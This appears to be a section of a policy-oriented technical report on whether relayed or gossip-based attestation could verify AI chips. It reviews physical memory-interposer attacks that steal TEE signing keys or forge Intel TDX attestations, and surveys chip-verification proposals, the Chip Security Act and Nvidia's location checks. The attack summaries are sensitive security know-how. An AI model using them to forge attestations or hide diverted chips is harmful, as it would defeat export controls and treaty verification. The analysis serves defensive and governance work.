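Since September 2025, several groups have shown that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply get around its TEE's protection with an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory type | Result for attestation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Stolen signing key for Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
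| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Stolen signing key for Intel SGX and TDX | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Genuine Intel TDX signature on a false measurement | $159 in parts |

Current cloud servers use DDR5, the newer type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could then sign false evidence outside any TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, adds that the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

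Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a design choice by Intel, whose earlier TEEs for PCs protected up to 512 megabytes of memory with stronger encryption. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a method that produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address, and it dropped some protection against tampering. AMD's processors are also vulnerable, but the key the team took there was a signing key from software running inside a protected virtual machine, not the processor's attestation key.

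In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged an attestation without stealing a key. They made the processor accept old data as current, and used this to give their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's hardware then signed the false measurement. Intel TDX's optional stronger mode for protecting memory does not prevent this forgery. DDRop also interferes with AMD's protected virtual machines, though the forged attestation was on Intel TDX.

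DDRop needs one brief visit to install the interposer. After that, an attacker who controls the server's software can carry out the rest of the attack through it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as possible ways to reach the hardware. The owner of an AI cluster wouldn't need any of these because they already have physical access.

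### What this means for GPUs

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, although Chuang and colleagues do not report taking any key from a GPU. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing the check. SecurityWeek explains that Nvidia's system relies on the CPU's attestation, so breaking the CPU's attestation also breaks Nvidia's.

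This combines the two failures, because the GPU's evidence was genuine but came from the wrong machine, and the hardware that should have exposed the mismatch was broken. Putting the GPU report inside the CPU's signed evidence, as Patidar and colleagues do, would not help, because anyone who can forge the CPU's evidence can include any GPU report.

The GPU's signature would still identify a real chip. If an owner used one GPU's evidence for two servers, a regulator who compared device identities could notice the repeat. But the regulator could not tell which server the GPU was in, or whether it was doing the work the owner claimed.

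### How the chipmakers responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope after the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia's confidential mode also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

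AMD has occasionally gone further than its stated protections require. In December 2025, it released fixes for a different flaw that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. However, a software update may not be able to fix TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through software updates, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

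The chipmakers' position makes sense for a cloud customer, who can choose an operator with guards and locked server rooms, but not for a regulator inspecting the operator.

Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of 7.5 for CVE-2026-33697 with lower scores for several hardware flaws, and with TEE.fail and WireTap, which have no CVE number. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the technology. But the missing CVE numbers may reflect what vendors consider in scope more than how much damage the attacks can do. For a regulator inspecting a chip's owner, TEE.fail is probably the more serious problem, because changing the protocol won't fix it.

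### One false entry, many believers

A forger with a stolen attestation key could fool even a regulator that contacts the machine directly, by signing the nonce the regulator sends. Relaying increases the damage because other machines then rely on the same mistaken check.

Automata provides software that checks Intel attestations on 11 blockchains, and many other projects build on it. The Ritual employee's essay reports that a forged TEE.fail attestation passed Automata's check on a test network. Three projects that rely on the software, ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi, would therefore lose their guarantees, although nobody had attacked them individually. Some of Automata's other users have extra controls, such as lists of approved machines.

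Every machine in a gossip network is a verifier, and the weakest one can determine whether the network accepts an unapproved machine. Careful Whisper's machines don't warn one another about failed attestations, so an unapproved machine can fail many checks and still needs to pass only one.

If one machine in every 1,000 still has verification software with the relay flaw, an unapproved machine would need about 1,000 random meetings, on average, to meet one. At two meetings per one-minute round, that would take a little over eight hours. If the relay attack then succeeded, gossip would carry the false entry to 100,000 machines in about 14 minutes, and they would skip their own checks. An owner who controls the network could presumably arrange the meeting sooner. A regulator who checked every machine directly would need to update only one verifier.

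Somebody who stole one processor's key could use it to sign evidence for several imaginary machines. A central verifier that recorded processor identities would receive the same identity repeatedly. In a gossip network, a different real machine might check each imaginary machine, and none would detect the repetition.

### Proof of place and custody

After the attacks, many TEE operators added checks on where a machine is and who controls it. WireTap recommended that networks stop letting anyone with a valid attestation join as a trusted node. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response already had such restrictions or introduced them.

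Ordinary evidence contains little to support these checks. For instance, an Intel attestation from Google's cloud does not include a statement from Google that the machine is in one of its data centres. The essay argues that the same firmware running in a private basement would produce identical-looking evidence. Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud attestations do include the operator's signature.

Intel has published a more general method called Platform Ownership Endorsement. An operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier, and a verifier compares that identifier with the one in the processor's evidence. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so old endorsements stop working. When the essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent. An endorsement signed by an independent inspector would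 be more useful to a regulator than one signed by the inspected company, which would add little.

Proof of Cloud, a project by several companies that use TEEs, relies on such outsiders. In its first stage, the only one in operation, human witnesses confirm that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. The essay's main objection is that checking each processor by hand doesn't scale, but that may matter less to a regulator with paid inspectors. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 25,000 CPUs if each server has eight GPUs and two CPUs. At five minutes per CPU, one round of checks would take one person roughly 2,100 hours, or about a year of work.

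A visit, however, shows only where a processor was that day. The owner could install an interposer the next morning, and the one described in DDRop takes minutes to install. Proof of Cloud plans to add continuous monitoring at a later stage.

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule of accepting only listed processors in places known to be physically secure. This would stop anyone from using a key stolen elsewhere to vouch for a machine in the cluster. The rule depends on someone other than the inspected company guarding the site. Timing a chip's replies to estimate its location also becomes less reliable once its key is stolen, because the measurement locates whoever is using the key.

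Better hardware could eventually reduce the need for guards. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that outsiders can inspect without destroying them. It is also developing a signing device that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the chip instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The signing-device programme alone will take four years.

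## Where relayed attestation would fit in plans to verify AI chips

Chips that reliably protect their keys from their owners are still years away, but governments are already deciding how to verify existing chips. In most published plans, the verifier gets a chip's status directly from the chip's own server, a device beside it, or a person on the site. No published plan appears to have accelerators relay one another's attestations by gossip.

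Using relayed attestation to verify AI chips would combine two separate literatures. Researchers who study gossip and collective attestation write about sensors, cars and cloud servers, while people who write about AI verification discuss export controls, treaties and inspectors. Neither group seems to have studied relaying attestations across an accelerator cluster.

### What the international proposals rely on

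*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only four include verification mechanisms built into the chips. None of the categories covers machines reporting on one another.

Inspectors reduce the need for relays because someone in the building can collect evidence from every chip over the local network. Koopmanschap and Barten list inspectors, surprise inspections, tamper-proof cameras, and on-chip and off-chip monitoring among the measures in the Oxford Martin School's 2025 report on verification, by Harack and colleagues.

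Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe flexHEG, a system that would add two parts to an accelerator. A Guarantee Processor would monitor whether the accelerator is working within agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. The design would be open source so that rival countries could each look for backdoors. With flexHEG, a developer could show that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model or the data.

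FlexHEG comes closer to relaying than the other proposals. One of its 25 requirements is that the devices can authenticate one another over confidential links, so that they can coordinate on workloads that span many accelerators. In one example, the devices count the operations in a training run across several accelerators, so some of them presumably have to accept counts from others to reach a single total. But none of the requirements calls for one processor to attest another's state to an outside verifier.

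Two of the other requirements would fix weaknesses in today's relayed attestations. The devices would keep accurate time, so they could date their own evidence. They would also store data in a way meant to prevent false claims made with a stolen key.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with these parts built in would displace older designs in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If one started now, that would be between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing accelerators would be faster, but retrofitted parts might be easier for an attacker to detach.

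A firmware change would be faster still, and one version would make it less of a problem when a chip stops reporting. The chip would periodically need a new licence from its manufacturer or a regulator, and the regulator could withhold the licence until it had evidence of compliance. A chip that stopped reporting would then stop working when its licence ran out, whether its owner had hidden it or its network connection had failed. Harack and colleagues' report also includes this kind of licensing.

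*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months. The first uses security features in the chips themselves. The second and third use separate devices that tap the traffic between chips or measure things like power use. The last three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

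Each layer should eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own, so a false attestation might still conflict with the power readings or an engineer's account. Relaying would give the verifier another route to the first layer's evidence, but it would not add a seventh layer or correct false evidence from a chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and tries to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. If monitoring that data were enough to verify an agreement, the chips would presumably not have to attest to one another, and there would be no attestations to relay.

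| Plan | What the verifier receives | Where it comes from | Who the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Claims about how the chips were used | Guarantee Processors | The processors' designers and auditors, and whoever checks the enclosures |
| Six layers: on-chip features | Records of the chips' activity | The chips | The chips' designers and manufacturers |
| Six layers: taps and sensors | Traffic data and physical measurements | Separate devices | Whoever vetted and installed the devices |
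| Six layers: personnel | Testimony and intelligence | People | Those people |
| Careful Whisper, if a verifier used it | A list of machines that passed attestation | Any machine in the cluster | The hardware and code of every relay |

### Clusters with mixed hardware

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats attestation as an open question for machines whose parts are separate units (disaggregated) or come from different makers (mixed).

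There has been some progress since, including Google's method for disaggregated machines and Intel's combined check of a CPU and its GPUs. But in 2026, Nvidia's engineers still described attesting a single rack as a challenge, and no public scheme appears to cover a whole cluster with accelerators from several makers.

Careful Whisper's bridging between attestation systems offers a partial answer, but nobody has tested it on accelerators.

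### The Chip Security Act

Current American policy aims more narrowly to find out where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

The bill is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that he had not signalled support for the measures before. Congress was expected to release the text within days but had not yet voted on it.

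Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, giving owners time to move incriminating items off-site.

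Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that gives the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. A company attestation here seems to mean a statement by the company, not evidence signed by hardware. None of these options relays one chip's status through another, although the wording Rehman quotes seems broad enough to permit it.

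The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Foster acknowledged that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so his account is hard to check. Still, Nvidia has since announced its own requirement that some foreign customers verify their chips' locations.

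### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. IANS reports that the software will verify the identity and location of the neoclouds' chips for audits by the Commerce Department.

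Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, from all makers, in a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or said what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

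A program on each server collects signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service without relaying it through peers. The service returns a pass or fail, and the customer can see the results on a dashboard and download them in a report. Nvidia says the checks run daily or on demand. It publishes the program's source code so that customers can see what the program collects.

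This attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The tool can monitor the health of older H100s and H200s, but a regulator would need another way to verify their identity and firmware.

It is also unclear how the tool establishes location. Nvidia says the service groups servers by the site where they are enrolled, but doesn't mention measuring distance. Unless Nvidia adds such a measurement, an audit may depend partly on the location the customer entered.

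### Why gossip cannot carry a location check

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would have such a conflict if it ran them, because it would be checking its own customers.

CSET compared methods of locating chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central system that times chips' replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. CSET concludes that the cost would be feasible but not trivial, and that the method has significant shortcomings that have been discussed too little.

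Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a timed check in which a "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. GPS would not work as well, because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

If the reply takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the greatest possible distance is

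c × t / 2

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. According to Voltgrid News, CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it might not be enough near a border, such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia.

Relaying a chip's reply by gossip would make the distance measurement useless. If the reply took 14 seconds to pass through a cluster, the formula would show only that the chip was within 2.1 million kilometres, so it could be anywhere on Earth. Relays could still carry the signed result of a measurement that a nearby landmark had already made. The regulator would have to trust the landmark's clock and position, so the company under inspection should not run the landmark.

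### The dispute over on-chip verification

Supporters of on-chip verification argue that no other method can observe a chip's work as closely. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any layer. Some of these features are already common because they improve customers' own security. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that delay-based location checks have already been demonstrated on H100s. CSET finds that timed checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as companies deploy more chips.

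The checks can be useful even if they can be broken. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. To keep smuggling on this scale, someone would have to defeat the checks on a huge number of chips without leaving evidence. A state that secretly broke a treaty would have a similar problem if it needed thousands of chips for several months, and some of its staff might reveal the violation.

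The main objection is that the owner has physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with this access may be able to extract the key that location checks rely on. They propose identifying GPUs by physical differences in the hardware instead. Their method was up to 100 percent accurate, but only in small-scale tests. Baker and colleagues add that a state may not trust the chips' suppliers, and that existing chips may be so insecure that they need replacing.

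Some objections would apply even if nobody could compromise the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because they are often inside servers in complicated and opaque infrastructure. Someone in a prohibited country can also use a chip in a permitted one over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify.

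In August 2025, Nvidia argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. This answers the objection to kill switches, but any new reporting software could still have bugs that attackers could exploit.

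The supporters' case is stronger for export controls, because an agency that misses some smuggled chips can still benefit from finding others. A treaty strengthens the sceptics' case, since a state that limited its own AI development on the basis of false attestations could fall behind a rival. Baker and colleagues are optimistic in the long run, but they expect that states will probably be able to get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until the technology improves substantially.

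### One cooperative operator

Relaying is safest when an honest company wants to check its own cluster or voluntarily show the cluster's state to a regulator. The company controls the relays but has no reason to falsify their reports. The main threat is then malware or an outside attacker, roughly the software adversary that Careful Whisper is designed to resist.

Such a company can usually reach all its servers already, and checking them directly is not much work. A local collector could gather the evidence and pass it to the regulator without evaluating it. The regulator would need only one connection to the site and could still check every signature.

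Gossip would be more useful if the servers needed to verify one another, for example before one sent a confidential model to another. The regulator could then read a record the cluster already kept for internal use. Gossip might also help if the collector failed, though a second collector would probably be simpler.

The gossip record would contain a good deal of information about the cluster:

| Information in the record | What a reader could learn |
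|---|---|
| Machine identities | The number of machines, and which ones the company has added or replaced |
| Attestation criteria | Hardware and firmware versions, including any with known weaknesses |
| Attestation times | Which machines have been offline, and for how long |

Gossip gives every participating machine a copy of this information, whereas direct checks send it only to the verifier. That may not matter in a cluster with one user, but a cloud company often has many customers. If the relay ran inside customers' virtual machines, one customer might be able to count another's servers and see what firmware they used. The cloud company could avoid this by keeping each customer's gossip separate, but it would then need another way to assemble a complete record.

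### Export checks abroad

An American agency checking exported chips mainly wants to know whether they are still where the buyer said they would be. Relayed attestation would not help much with this, and could make it harder to notice that chips had moved.

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 10,000 GPUs and secretly sends 500 to a prohibited country. If a landmark near the Malaysian site timed each chip, the 500 would answer too slowly or not at all. But the company could connect the 500 to the other chips over the internet and let them take part in gossip. They would still be genuine chips with approved firmware, so the record would correctly show that all 10,000 had passed attestation. An agency that took the record as evidence of the chips' location would miss the diversion.

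A local collector would have the same weakness unless it timed the replies. Direct checks from a landmark are therefore better, and neoclouds normally have the internet connections that these checks need. Martin reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to confirm its products are still there.

The buyer would own the relays, and might be a legitimate cloud company or a front for smugglers. The United States treats this risk as higher in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and its new rules require export licences for advanced chips sent there. A sales executive at one Nvidia partner told Martin that even honest customers in Malaysia now face extra compliance work, but that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

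Collecting attestations locally makes more sense at sites without an internet connection. During an on-site audit, an inspector could confirm that the chips were present and copy their signed records from one machine. If the chips could reliably date those records, the inspector would also get evidence about the months since the last visit, which would partly address Rehman's worry about predictable inspections. Gossip could assemble the records, but an ordinary collector on the site's network could too.

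An export agency needs fairly little information for this purpose. It could compare the chips' identities with its licence records and check whether each chip was in an approved place. A complete gossip record would also show how often a company's machines failed and when it upgraded them, which the company may want to keep private.

Fleet Intelligence collects still more, including power use, temperature and how heavily each GPU is working. The Center for AI Safety stresses that under the bill, companies rather than the government would prove where their chips were. The government might therefore see less data directly, but a company could still have to share operational data with Nvidia.

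### Rival states

Under an agreement between rival states, each would inspect clusters on the other's territory. The host would control the relays, the network and the building, and could probably afford to extract keys from chips. The other side would therefore have little reason to trust an unsigned record from the cluster's own machines.

Having to trust the chips' manufacturer would also be a problem. If China checked Nvidia GPUs in the United States, it would have to rely on certificates from an American company, and the United States would face the same problem with Chinese accelerators. Gossip between the two kinds of chip would not solve this, because a verdict from a bridging machine would still depend on the original manufacturer's keys.

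FlexHEG offers a more plausible basis for relaying. If both states had inspected the Guarantee Processors and trusted their enclosures, each might accept what one processor reported about another. The states would also have to agree that the relay software was safe and keep inspecting the enclosures. They would need to place much less trust in a collector that only forwarded signed evidence.

Each state would also worry about what the other learned. A list of machines would reveal the size of a cluster, and a series of lists would show how fast it was growing. Firmware versions could help the other state plan a cyberattack. The host could reveal less by sending only the number of chips that passed, but the other state would then have to trust whatever machine produced the total. FlexHEG is meant to avoid this tradeoff by having a trusted processor examine the confidential data on site and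 release only the conclusion.

Missing reports might be easier to handle under a treaty than in an ordinary gossip network. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Since the host would own all the relays, the agreement could also hold the host responsible for every missing report unless it let inspectors examine the machine. Inspectors might still have to deal with dozens of ordinary breakdowns a day in a large cluster.

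Even a perfect record would cover only the clusters that the host had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located the facilities of only about 15 percent of them. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A state that hid 5,000 chips in an ordinary building could keep them out of the gossip network.
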